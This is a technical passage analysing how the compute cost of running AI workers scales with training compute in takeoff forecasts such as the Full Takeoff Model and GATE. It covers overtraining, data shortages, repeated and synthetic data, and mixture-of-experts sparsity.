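Better software widens the difference between the Full Takeoff Model and the square-root rule. In the model, any software gain reduces the physical compute needed to train AGI and to run it by the same factor. If software becomes 10,000 times as efficient, training AGI takes 1e32 physical FLOP instead of 1e36, and each copy runs on a ten-thousandth of the compute. If the square-root rule applied to physical compute, using 10,000 times less training compute would give a model 100 times smaller, and each copy would still need a hundredth of the compute to run. The training cluster is 10,000 times slower in both cases, but it could still run 6 trillion copies in the Full Takeoff Model, compared with only 550 million under the rule. These counts therefore depend heavily on how much software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI in practice.

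*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, also criticises using a single multiplier for software. The reviewer cites a comparison in which the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with scale. Extending that trend from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP would make the gain about 150 times larger than a constant multiplier implies. That is a long extrapolation from one change of design, and it concerns training, so it isn't evidence that running cost would improve as much.

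Davidson's report uses the square-root rule for a different purpose, to help estimate how much more compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks. His overall best guess is 10,000 times as much, and one line of evidence he considers is brain size. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ in humans, he guesses that a 10-fold increase in size would cover the difference in ability. Under the square-root rule, a model 10 times larger might take 100 times as much compute to train.

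The reviewer found some support for this in comparisons between species. Cats have about 250 million neurons in the cortex and, at two weeks old, reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Humans have 16.3 billion and reach that stage at eight months. That is 65 times as many neurons and about 17 times as much learning time, so learning time rises with brain size, though less than proportionally. But the reviewer knew of no such evidence for differences between people, which are what Davidson extrapolated.

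### Digital workers in GATE

*GATE* makes running cost depend on the task. The model places all labour tasks on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and calculates the number of digital workers on task i as

N_i = C_i / R_i

where C_i is the runtime compute that goes to the task and R_i is the compute needed to match one human worker at it. Both are in effective FLOP per year, so better software reduces the physical cost of a worker in direct proportion, as in the Full Takeoff Model. The definition rests on human output and makes no reference to tokens.

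The requirement R_i has two factors. With the symbols slightly changed to avoid a clash with Davidson's m,

R_i = max(1, c_i / C_T)^s × 10^(γ0 + γ1·i)

The power of ten is the minimum running cost, which by default ranges from 1e15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 1e24 FLOP a year for the hardest.

The other factor is a penalty for using a model with too little training. The penalty is (c_i/C_T)^s, where c_i is the training compute that the task requires, C_T is the compute used in the largest training run so far, and s is 2 by default. If a task requires 10 times as much training compute as the largest run, extra runtime compute can make up for the shortfall, but each digital worker then needs 100 times as much of it. The penalty cannot exceed 100,000, so AI cannot perform tasks that require more than about 316 times the training compute of the largest run. Once the largest run is big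 enough for a task, the penalty no longer applies, and further training does not change the runtime compute needed for that task.

The compute estimates at both ends of the scale come from rough analogies. For the easy end, the developers chose character recognition, one of the first tasks that computers automated. They assumed a million FLOP per character and 20 characters per second, or about 6e14 FLOP a year, and rounded this up to 1e15. For the hard end, they started from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 3e22 FLOP a year. They raised this by one to two orders of magnitude, to 1e24, because the brain is very efficient. They allow for each estimate to be off by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

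At the hard end, a digital worker needs 3.2e16 FLOP/s, about twice Davidson's figure for AGI. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because the models are not independent. Both take their training requirements from Bio Anchors, and according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch also coded the Full Takeoff Model and ran its simulations.

The number of digital workers depends heavily on what they do. When *GATE's* simulations begin, in 2025, 1e28 effective FLOP a year is available for running AI. That would support 10 trillion digital workers if it were all used for the easiest task, but 10,000 if it were all used for the hardest task and any model could do it.

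### The cost exponent that GATE's defaults imply

*GATE* does not state a cost exponent, but its defaults imply one. The largest training run at the start uses 5e25 FLOP, and automating every task takes 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude more. By default, new tasks start to become automatable when 55 percent of those orders of magnitude remain, so going from the first newly automated task to the last takes 5.94 orders of magnitude of extra training compute.

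A tenth of tasks are automatable from the start. The other 90 percent of the scale accounts for 8.1 of the nine orders of magnitude in running cost, which gives

a = 8.1 / 5.94 ≈ 1.4

The calculation should exclude the rise in running cost across tasks that AI can already do. Including it would mean dividing all nine orders of magnitude by 5.94, which gives an exponent of 1.5. The training gap is also defined inconsistently, since the equation for automation measures it from the initial 10 percent of tasks and the explanation of the default measures it from 20 percent. If the gap starts at 20 percent, running cost rises by 7.2 orders of magnitude across it and the exponent is 1.2. One heading gives the default as 52 percent instead of 55, which would raise the exponent slightly under either definition.

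The exponent is above 1 under all these readings, more than twice the value in the square-root rule. Users can change the defaults, but within the recommended ranges the exponent falls to about 0.5 only if they combine the highest training requirement (1e41 FLOP), the widest training gap and the smallest rise in running cost.

This exponent describes the cost of a worker on the hardest task AI can do, whereas the square-root rule describes the cost of a token. The two are compatible if harder tasks take more tokens. If FLOP per token followed the square-root rule, it would account for about 3 of the 8.1 orders of magnitude. A worker on the hardest task would then have to use more than 100,000 times as many tokens per second as a worker on the first newly automated task.

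*GATE*'s AI workers need little compute by the standard of the square-root rule, as the table comparing all the models shows, so *GATE* is not pessimistic about their number. The last column gives the time a worker's compute would take to produce one token from a dense model with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Case | Training compute | FLOP/s per worker | FLOP per token under the rule | Time per token |
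|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's task spreadsheet | 3e25 | 7.1e12 | 1.0e12 | 0.14 seconds |
| Davidson's 2035 spreadsheet | 1e29 | 2.9e13 | 5.8e13 | 2 seconds |
| Full Takeoff Model, AGI | 1e36 | 1.7e16 | 1.8e17 | 11 seconds |
| *GATE*, first newly automated task | 3.6e30 | 2.5e8 | 3.5e14 | 16 days |
| *GATE*, hardest task | 3.2e36 | 3.2e16 | 3.2e17 | 10 seconds |

The exponent is steep because the easy end of the scale is character recognition, which needed only a tiny network and so takes very little compute to run. But the default settings assign a running cost close to that of character recognition to a task that takes 3.6e30 FLOP of training, about 7,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. A compute-optimal model with that much training would need over a million times as much compute to run at one token per second. Either most of the newly automated tasks would suit much smaller models,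 or the low end of the running-cost scale is too low. Epoch AI describes the takeoff model's quantitative predictions as much less reliable than its qualitative ones, and this discrepancy supports that assessment.

### Is the training cluster free?

After training one model, a developer may want to use the same cluster to train the next, which may leave little compute for running AI workers.

This objection has limited force for the world as a whole, because most AI chips are not part of the largest training cluster. Davidson notes in the 2035 spreadsheet that other compute could run more AIs. *GATE's* starting values allow 200 times as much compute for running AI in a year as the largest training run used. That ratio may shrink as training runs grow. Davidson expects the largest run to use about a tenth of the world's AI compute a few years after investors recognise AI's potential. Even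 then, the other nine tenths could run nine times as many copies as the training cluster.

The objection is stronger for a single developer, which can't count on its rivals' chips and needs compute for research experiments as well as training. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in comments that the *GATE* paper does not discuss how much compute goes to experiments, which he thought took more than either training or useful inference. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, a shortage of compute for experiments can slow software progress however many AI researchers there are. The model also caps the share of the world's compute that runs AIs for software research at about 20 percent.

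If a developer could use only a fifth of its cluster to run models, Davidson's 424,000 tasks would fall to 85,000. A constant share reduces the count by the same factor at every budget, so the number of workers still grows as C^(1−a).

### Trading training for thinking time

Using more compute to run a model can make up for less training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Running a weaker model with a great deal of compute might therefore achieve full automation before anyone can afford to train AGI.

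Davidson gives an example with a training run of 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of what he assumes AGI requires. Compute that could run 100 billion copies of a full AGI might produce the output of 1 billion AGIs if it ran the weaker model instead. Each AGI-equivalent would take 100 times as much compute, but the workforce would still be enormous and would arrive sooner. He thinks this tradeoff could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

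*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that the Full Takeoff Model had this trade-off switched off by default at the time of the review. It rates this a high-severity problem because the results are very sensitive to the setting and developers would almost certainly make the trade. By Davidson's own figures, including the trade-off brings AGI forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario. His published summary, however, lists the trade-off as one reason his median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors.

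It is less clear how far the trade can go. Davidson thought the experiments supported a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it almost without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict, because in the theoretical model they had worked out, the trade stops at about three orders of magnitude. *GATE* includes the trade-off through the penalty on running cost, and its default ceiling of 100,000 allows training compute to fall by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, close to the reviewer's limit.

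Because of the trade-off, the running cost of an AI worker is partly a choice. A developer with spare runtime compute can get AI workers earlier by accepting fewer of them, each needing more compute to run. A formula based only on training compute leaves out this option.

### Does a larger model make work cheaper?

The *GATE* paper argues that larger models make digital workers cheaper, especially for complex tasks. In a review that Epoch AI published alongside the model, the reviewer questioned this because the largest models generally have the highest price per token. The reviewer suggested that a larger model might solve a problem more directly and so need fewer tokens, and asked for an explicit account of how inference costs scale with model size. The reviewer also wondered whether high prices partly reflect developers recovering their training costs, which would make them a poor guide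 to running costs.

This is a strong assumption. Suppose a task requires 1e31 FLOP of training and the largest run so far used 1e30. With the default settings, a tenfold larger run cuts the computation needed to do the task 100-fold. Under the square-root rule, the larger model uses 3.2 times as much computation per token, so it would have to finish the task with about 316 times fewer tokens. That may be realistic if the smaller model succeeds only once in hundreds of attempts, but it is much less plausible if the smaller model can already do the task fairly well.

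The opposite problem arises on easy tasks. *GATE* assumes that the most advanced models do all the automated work, but it keeps the cost of an easy task fixed however large those models become. Under the square-root rule, a model with 100 times the training compute would cost 10 times as much per token, even for work that its predecessor did equally well. Developers can avoid most of this extra cost by using smaller models for easier work, which the *Takeoff speeds report* lists among the advantages AIs have over people. The fixed cost is then a reasonable approximation, but the worker count includes models of different sizes, and the largest model's running cost applies only to the hardest tasks.

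Greenblatt also asked whether including inference compute changed *GATE's* results. In the Full Takeoff Model, including it would matter mainly if AGI were easy to train. If training AGI took 1e28 FLOP, and the default running cost were wrong by up to a factor of 100 in either direction, the training cluster could run anywhere from 600 to 6 million AGIs.

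## Smaller models trained on more data, and what a data shortage does

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. The developer pays for the extra training once and then saves on every token the model processes.

### Choosing a size for the model's whole life

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, set this trade-off out as an optimisation problem. They fix the loss instead of the training budget, and look for the model size and training data that minimise compute over the model's lifetime:

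6·N·D_train + 2·N·D_inference

D_inference is the number of tokens, in prompts and answers together, that the model will process in use. The developer has to guess it before training starts. No formula gives the best N directly, so they solve for it numerically, but the condition it must meet is simple. Let s be training's share of lifetime compute, which is 3D_train/(3D_train + D_inference). Shrinking the model by 1 percent saves 1 percent of the total, while adding 1 percent more training tokens costs only s percent. The two balance when

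s·αA/N^α = βB/D_train^β

If nobody uses the model, s is 1 and this is the Chinchilla condition. If the model will take as much compute to run as it took to train, s is one half. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the best model for a given training budget is then 2.6 times smaller than the Chinchilla optimum and is trained on about 140 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

The savings in total compute are moderate. In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. A model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much text, matches that quality and uses 28 percent less compute in total. Training it takes about 29 percent more compute, but processing each token in use takes 55 percent less.

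Counting money instead of FLOP strengthens the case for small models. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training but only 1 percent when writing answers. A compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that processes 2 trillion tokens in use needs only 1.3 percent more FLOP than the equally good model that needs the least. Under their assumption about chip speed, it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest equally good model.

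### How much smaller a model can get at the same loss

The Chinchilla formula also gives the saving from any amount of extra training. Start from a compute-optimal model with N₀ parameters and D₀ training tokens. Make it m times smaller and train it on d times as many tokens, so that training compute changes by a factor of d/m. The loss stays the same if

(A/N₀^α)·m^α + (B/D₀^β)·d^(−β) = A/N₀^α + B/D₀^β

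At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty B/D₀^β is α/β times the size penalty A/N₀^α. Dividing by the size penalty leaves

m^α + (α/β)·d^(−β) = 1 + α/β

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, rounded to α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the right-hand side is 2.214.

- Ten times the training compute means d = 10m. The solution is m = 5.9, where the two terms on the left are 1.826 and 0.388.
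- A hundred times the training compute means d = 100m, and the solution is m = 8.0.
- With unlimited training data the second term vanishes, so m = 2.214^(1/0.34), or 10.4. A model smaller than that can't reach the original loss however long it trains.

The table adds two milder cases. In every row, the original model is assumed to have been trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many tokens, as a multiple of D₀, the smaller model must process in use before the compute it saves equals the extra compute used to train it.

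| Reduction in size | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter | Use that repays the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 97 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 5.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 320 | 3.4 |
| 5.9-fold | 59-fold | 10-fold | 6,900 | 33 |
| 8.0-fold | 800-fold | 100-fold | 128,000 | 340 |

Halving the model's size takes little extra training compute, but the extra compute rises quickly with further reductions. A developer who had already used ten times the compute-optimal amount of training compute would need to run the model on about 6,000 times D₀ tokens to justify using 100 times that amount instead.

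Epoch AI has estimated that training with 100 times the compute cuts runtime compute about tenfold. The formula gives a slightly smaller saving. With the corrected constants, the saving is smaller still: 4.7-fold for ten times the training compute, 5.9-fold for 100 times, and a limit of 6.8-fold. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the constants to a different collection of text, which gives a limit of 5.9-fold. A tenfold saving is therefore possible but probably optimistic, and it would take more text per parameter than anyone in these studies has tried.

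A forecaster can overestimate running cost by putting the wrong training compute into the square-root rule. Suppose a developer spends ten times the compute-optimal amount on training to cut the running cost 5.9-fold. Applying the rule to the larger budget, with 20 tokens per parameter, would predict a model 3.2 times bigger than the compute-optimal one, and so overestimate the running cost about 19-fold.

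### Evidence from very long training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues had seldom trained models on more than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling across this whole range, as did errors on a broad set of benchmarks. But only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

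An earlier analysis by de Vries suggested that a model smaller than about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's loss, however much data it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues found no sign of such a size limit. Their runs don't rule one out, since loss also keeps falling as it approaches a floor, and the formula they use implies a limit at about 10 percent of the compute-optimal size.

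They also found that fits made at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overstate the gain from extra data. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to their runs several times, each time including longer ones, and the predicted gains shrank. The constants from runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter imply that a model could be up to about 400 times smaller with the same loss. Including runs up to 500 tokens per parameter reduces that factor to about 97, and including all the runs reduces it to 22. Even the last figure is doubtful, because none of the fits matched the long runs of the smallest model.

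*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem: both the Chinchilla law and a version designed to account for running cost predict loss less accurately for overtrained models. However, Sardana and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues, who found reliable scaling laws between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter. The formula seems a fair guide for twofold or threefold reductions in size, but the larger savings are extrapolated.

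### Small models that answer many times

The case for small models is stronger when a developer plans to generate several answers to each question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed the training compute and the compute per question, so smaller models got more attempts. They used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct.

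On a set of simple reasoning problems, the best overtrained model solved 57.9 percent with 37 million parameters, while the best model within the ordinary range of training tokens per parameter solved 18.4 percent with 901 million. Both took 2.56e19 FLOP to train, so the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. It also did better on the other seven tasks. Overtraining still helped after fine-tuning, though the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat. In practice, a developer would also need a way to tell which attempt was correct.

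The small model made about 27 attempts for each one by the large model, so both used the same compute per question. This result therefore doesn't mean that AI workers need less compute, even though the small model uses fewer FLOP per token. A forecast that lowers the FLOP per token for this reason should raise the number of tokens per worker to match.

### A lower cost or a lower exponent

A constant degree of overtraining lowers running cost once and leaves the exponent alone. The lifetime condition shows this too. Solving it for a given training budget C gives

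N = s^(1/(α+β))·G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

where G is the same constant as in the Chinchilla derivation. Training's share, s, appears only in the factor at the front. If developers always expect to spend half of a model's lifetime compute on running it, every model is 2.6 times smaller than the Chinchilla optimum, whatever the budget. The experiments agree with this. When Sardana and colleagues plotted loss against compute separately for each ratio from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, the lines were nearly parallel.

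Running cost grows more slowly than the square root of training compute while the number of training tokens per parameter is rising. If that number grows as C^g, where C is training compute, the exponent falls from 1/2 to (1−g)/2. Meta's smallest Llama models, a single product line built to be small, are an extreme case. Their training data grew from 1 trillion to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens while the models stayed at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so training compute rose about 17-fold and running cost hardly changed. Among larger models, tokens per parameter vary considerably even within a month. For June 2024, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 96 for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B.

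The ratio of training tokens to parameters can't keep rising indefinitely. Each further cut in model size takes more training compute than the one before, so it is worthwhile only if use grows much faster than training. The data requirement also grows quickly. If the ratio rises from 20 to 200 while training compute grows 100-fold, running cost scales with training compute to the power 0.25, but the training data has to grow 32-fold instead of 10-fold.

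### When fresh data runs out

If the supply of text instead stops growing, D stays fixed. Since C = 6ND, a developer who uses all of a larger compute budget must then increase N in proportion to C, and the cost exponent becomes 1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while compute for pretraining (the initial training on general text) grows fourfold. If training data grew only as fast as web text, the exponent would be 0.98.

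The table compares these cases as training compute rises from 1e26 to 1e28 FLOP. An epoch is one pass through the training text, and the token counts include repeats.

| Case | Training tokens at 1e28 | FLOP per token at 1e26 | FLOP per token at 1e28 | Average exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 183 trillion | 1.8e12 | 1.8e13 | 0.5 |
| 140 tokens per parameter | 483 trillion | 6.9e11 | 6.9e12 | 0.5 |
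| Ratio rises from 20 to 200 | 577 trillion | 1.8e12 | 5.8e12 | 0.25 |
| Text fixed, one epoch | 18 trillion | 1.8e12 | 1.8e14 | 1 |
| Text fixed, four epochs at 1e28 | 73 trillion | 1.8e12 | 4.6e13 | 0.7 |

In the fixed-text case with one epoch, the final cost per token is about 30 times that in the case with deepening overtraining. The number of workers that the training cluster could support also stops growing, because it depends on D.

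When the shortage will start to limit training is uncertain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a later forecast from the same group, in which training sets match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. The shortage affects the largest models first, because a smaller model trained on all the available text can still have hundreds of tokens per parameter.

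### Repeating the text

The simplest response to a data shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four epochs, or passes over the same text, were nearly as good as fresh data. In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. In their formula, four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 times the original amount of text, 16 epochs to 10.5 times, and no number of epochs to more than about 16 times.

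If repeated tokens were as good as new ones, training for four epochs would let a developer follow the square-root rule while compute grew 16-fold, because model size and training tokens could each grow fourfold. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would take about 1.7 years. Sixteen epochs would allow about 3.4 years of growth. Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters, which would put the exponent just below 0.5.

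A more recent paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), contradicts that advice. Its scaling law includes a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. In the paper's experiments, each further epoch did more damage than the last, and the damage was greater in larger models. Under this law, the best choice beyond a certain budget is a larger model trained for fewer epochs. With 500 million tokens of text and 2e19 FLOP, that meant 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, compared with 950 million and seven under the older law. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 compared with 19.3, but it costs 2.3 times as much to run.

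Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older study's use of loss constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' data, which fitted its own runs poorly. When they refitted the constants, the two analyses agreed.

The cost exponents implied by their recommended model sizes depend heavily on weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero during training.

| Unique tokens | Weight decay | Training compute | Recommended parameters | Implied exponent |
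|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | Standard | 3e18 to 1e19 | 350 million to 3 billion | 1.8 |
| 250 million | Strong | 3e18 to 1e19 | 350 million to 1 billion | 0.9 |
| 500 million | Standard | 1e19 to 3e19 | 700 million to 5 billion | 1.8 |
| 500 million | Strong | 1e19 to 3e19 | 830 million to 2.5 billion | 1.0 |

With standard weight decay, the exponent exceeds 1 because the model trains on fewer total tokens as the budget grows. Strong weight decay lowers the exponent to about 1 and gives a lower loss at the larger budgets. These budgets are over 100 times what one pass at 20 tokens per parameter would use, so developers would reach them well after fresh text ran out. Between the start of the shortage and these budgets, the recommended model sizes imply an average exponent of about 0.7.

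These models are all tiny, and their budgets are far below those in takeoff forecasts. The direction of the effect is still informative, because a data shortage raises the exponent in every row.

### Would developers keep enlarging the model?

The exponent is 1 only if developers keep spending their whole budget on model size, and they may have little reason to. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that, with weight decay up to 30 times the usual setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. It followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss was already within 0.04 of the 3.43 limit. Making that model ten times larger would multiply its running cost by ten and lower the loss by about 1 percent.

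*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for restraint. The Chinchilla formula implies that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in the paper's experiments the increase was larger for larger models.

An alternative to a larger model is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Kim and colleagues found that three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Baron and colleagues worked out the best use of compute for a fixed body of text. As compute increased, model size and epochs levelled off, and the number of models in the ensemble grew roughly in proportion to compute. Every model in the ensemble has to be run, so the exponent relating running cost to training compute is again close to 1.

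By their rule of thumb, adding a second model to form an ensemble becomes worthwhile at about 1.4e4·U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, this is 1.5e29 FLOP, about 300 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. They tested at most 400 million tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that ensembles are some years away for the largest runs.

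A developer can also avoid running the whole ensemble by training a single model to imitate it, a method called distillation. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight into a single model with 300 million parameters, which kept 83 percent of the improvement at an eighth of the running cost. If distillation also works at large scale, a data shortage would make training less productive without making each token much more expensive.

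### Stretching the supply

Better training methods get more from the same text. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text as an extra exercise, which was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data and did not raise the running cost. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed under the square-root rule grows by that factor every four months. The best method that Kim and colleagues tried, which combined large models, ensembles and strong weight decay, was worth 5.2 times as much data, enough to cover about two years of growth in the text needed. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language. Data may also become expensive before it becomes unavailable. *Practical Scaling Laws* finds that the best plan then shifts gradually towards smaller datasets and more epochs.

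Synthetic data, text that a model writes, could in principle remove the limit. If synthetic tokens were as useful as human ones, D could keep growing with compute and the exponent would stay near 0.5. Qin and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea by having a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, tables or lists of answers. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on the rewritten text and compared them with models trained on repeated copies of the original.

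Paraphrases helped the smallest models more than repetition did, but their benefit shrank quickly as models grew. Extrapolated to a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the fit implies that unlimited paraphrasing would help only as much as adding about 3 percent more new text, compared with about 150 percent for unlimited repetition. For a model the size of Llama 3's largest with a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the figure for repetition falls to about 20 percent, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives 1,500 percent at any size.

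The truth probably lies between these. The constants from Qin and colleagues would predict a loss about 2 percent higher in Muennighoff and colleagues' largest four-epoch comparison. That is four times the increase Muennighoff's team measured, although the two teams used different text. For paraphrasing, Qin and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Kang and colleagues, who found that training was 5 to 10 times faster with a mixture containing about 30 percent rephrased text. Qin and colleagues also used a weak model to write the paraphrases in their own test. A stronger model could add knowledge that the original documents lack, but it would use more compute per token written.

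## Sparse models that use a fraction of their parameters per token

Overtraining cuts running cost by making the whole model smaller. Developers can also cut it by keeping the model large but using only a small part of it on each token. Such models are called sparse, and the usual design is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token.

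The square-root rule comes from experiments on dense models. Sparsity could lower running cost by a fixed factor, as a constant degree of overtraining does, or make it grow more slowly with training compute.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's list of numbers separately. In a sparse model, many smaller networks, the experts, take the place of the single feed-forward network, and a small matrix called the router chooses between them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe the standard layer, which handles each token in four steps:

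1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix with one row per expert. This gives each expert a score.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each selected expert processes the token.
4. The layer rescales the selected experts' scores so that they add up to 1, multiplies each expert's output by its score and adds the results together.

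The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Without a correction, it may send most tokens to a few experts and waste the others. Sarkar and colleagues counter this by adding a term to each expert's score in step 2. The term rises during training if the expert has been getting too few tokens. Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts do significantly better than models without them.

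One of the models that Sarkar and colleagues trained has 128 experts in each sparse layer and uses two of them for each token. It has 250 billion parameters, of which 8.5 billion are active. A forward pass takes about 1.7e10 FLOP per token, 29 times less than in a dense model of the same size. The router adds a little arithmetic, but *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that the 6ND formula, using active parameters for N, is close to a detailed count at every level of sparsity.

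The inactive parameters still store what the model has learned. Abnar and colleagues cite experiments by Jelassi and colleagues in which adding experts kept improving performance on memorisation. On reasoning, the gains levelled off, and the sparse models fell behind dense models with the same total number of parameters. Roughly, the total number of parameters limits how much information a model can store, and the active number limits how much computation it can do on each token.

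### Lower loss for the same compute

Abnar and colleagues trained models in which between 0 and 98 percent of the experts were inactive, with compute budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, as long as their total size could grow freely. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could be trained on more tokens with the same budget.

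Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the gain from sparsity as the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one experiment, they held the FLOP per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. The lowest share of active experts they tried, 0.8 percent, always gave the lowest loss. The gain also grew with the compute budget. In their fitted formula, the gain for a model with about 3 percent of its experts active grows by roughly a quarter for every tenfold rise in compute.

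A test of the formula compared a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, to a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had a lower final loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, while using about a seventh of the compute both to train and to run. Overtraining a dense model reduces the compute needed to run it by less, about fivefold to sixfold, and takes ten times as much training compute.

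### Where sparse models do worse

Two models with the same loss may not be equally good at a task. Abnar and colleagues found that among models with equal loss, sparsity made no difference to language understanding or general knowledge, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. The researchers suspected that the sparse models did too little computation per token, and thought the gap might shrink at larger training budgets, where the best number of active parameters is higher.

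Longer answers are another way to add computation. Abnar and colleagues gave school-level maths problems to a family of Qwen models and varied the length of the worked answers. Accuracy rose with length for every model, and each extra word helped the one sparse model more than would be expected for a dense model with as many active parameters. If sparse models have to write more to match dense ones on hard tasks, an AI worker built on a sparse model would need more tokens, which would offset part of the saving per token in forecasts. One sparse model is too little evidence to estimate the size of this effect.

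### Memory and communication

A sparse model reduces arithmetic but not memory use. The next token may use any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 250 billion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven 80-gigabyte chips.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) works out how many experts give the lowest loss when memory is limited. It fits a version of the Chinchilla formula to over 280 models that send each token to one expert.

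| Training compute | Best number of experts with 80 GB | Best number of experts with 640 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 1e22 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 1e23 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 1e24 | 1 (dense) | 16 |

With a fixed amount of memory, the best model becomes denser as the compute budget grows, because once the total size can't increase, extra compute is better spent on using more of the parameters for each token. Abnar and colleagues found the same pattern when they fixed the total number of parameters, although they state the opposite in one line of their discussion.

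Sparse models can still outperform dense ones when memory is limited. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained three models with 1.1 billion parameters each on the same compute budget. The models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and used 36 and 61 percent less compute per token, respectively. A leading developer can also spread one model over many chips, so the memory of a single server is not a firm limit for the models in takeoff forecasts.

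Spreading the experts across chips adds delay, because in each sparse layer the chips must send every token's numbers to wherever its selected experts are stored and then collect the results. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that, in training on 512 chips, the sparsest models they considered took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse. Dividing the experts into smaller pieces, which lowers the loss for a given number of FLOP, raised the time per FLOP by up to 2.7 times. Their training software was fairly basic, so better engineering may reduce these slowdowns. Counting FLOP alone still overstates what sparsity saves, though a 1.7-fold slowdown is small compared with a sevenfold gain.

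### A lower constant or a lower exponent

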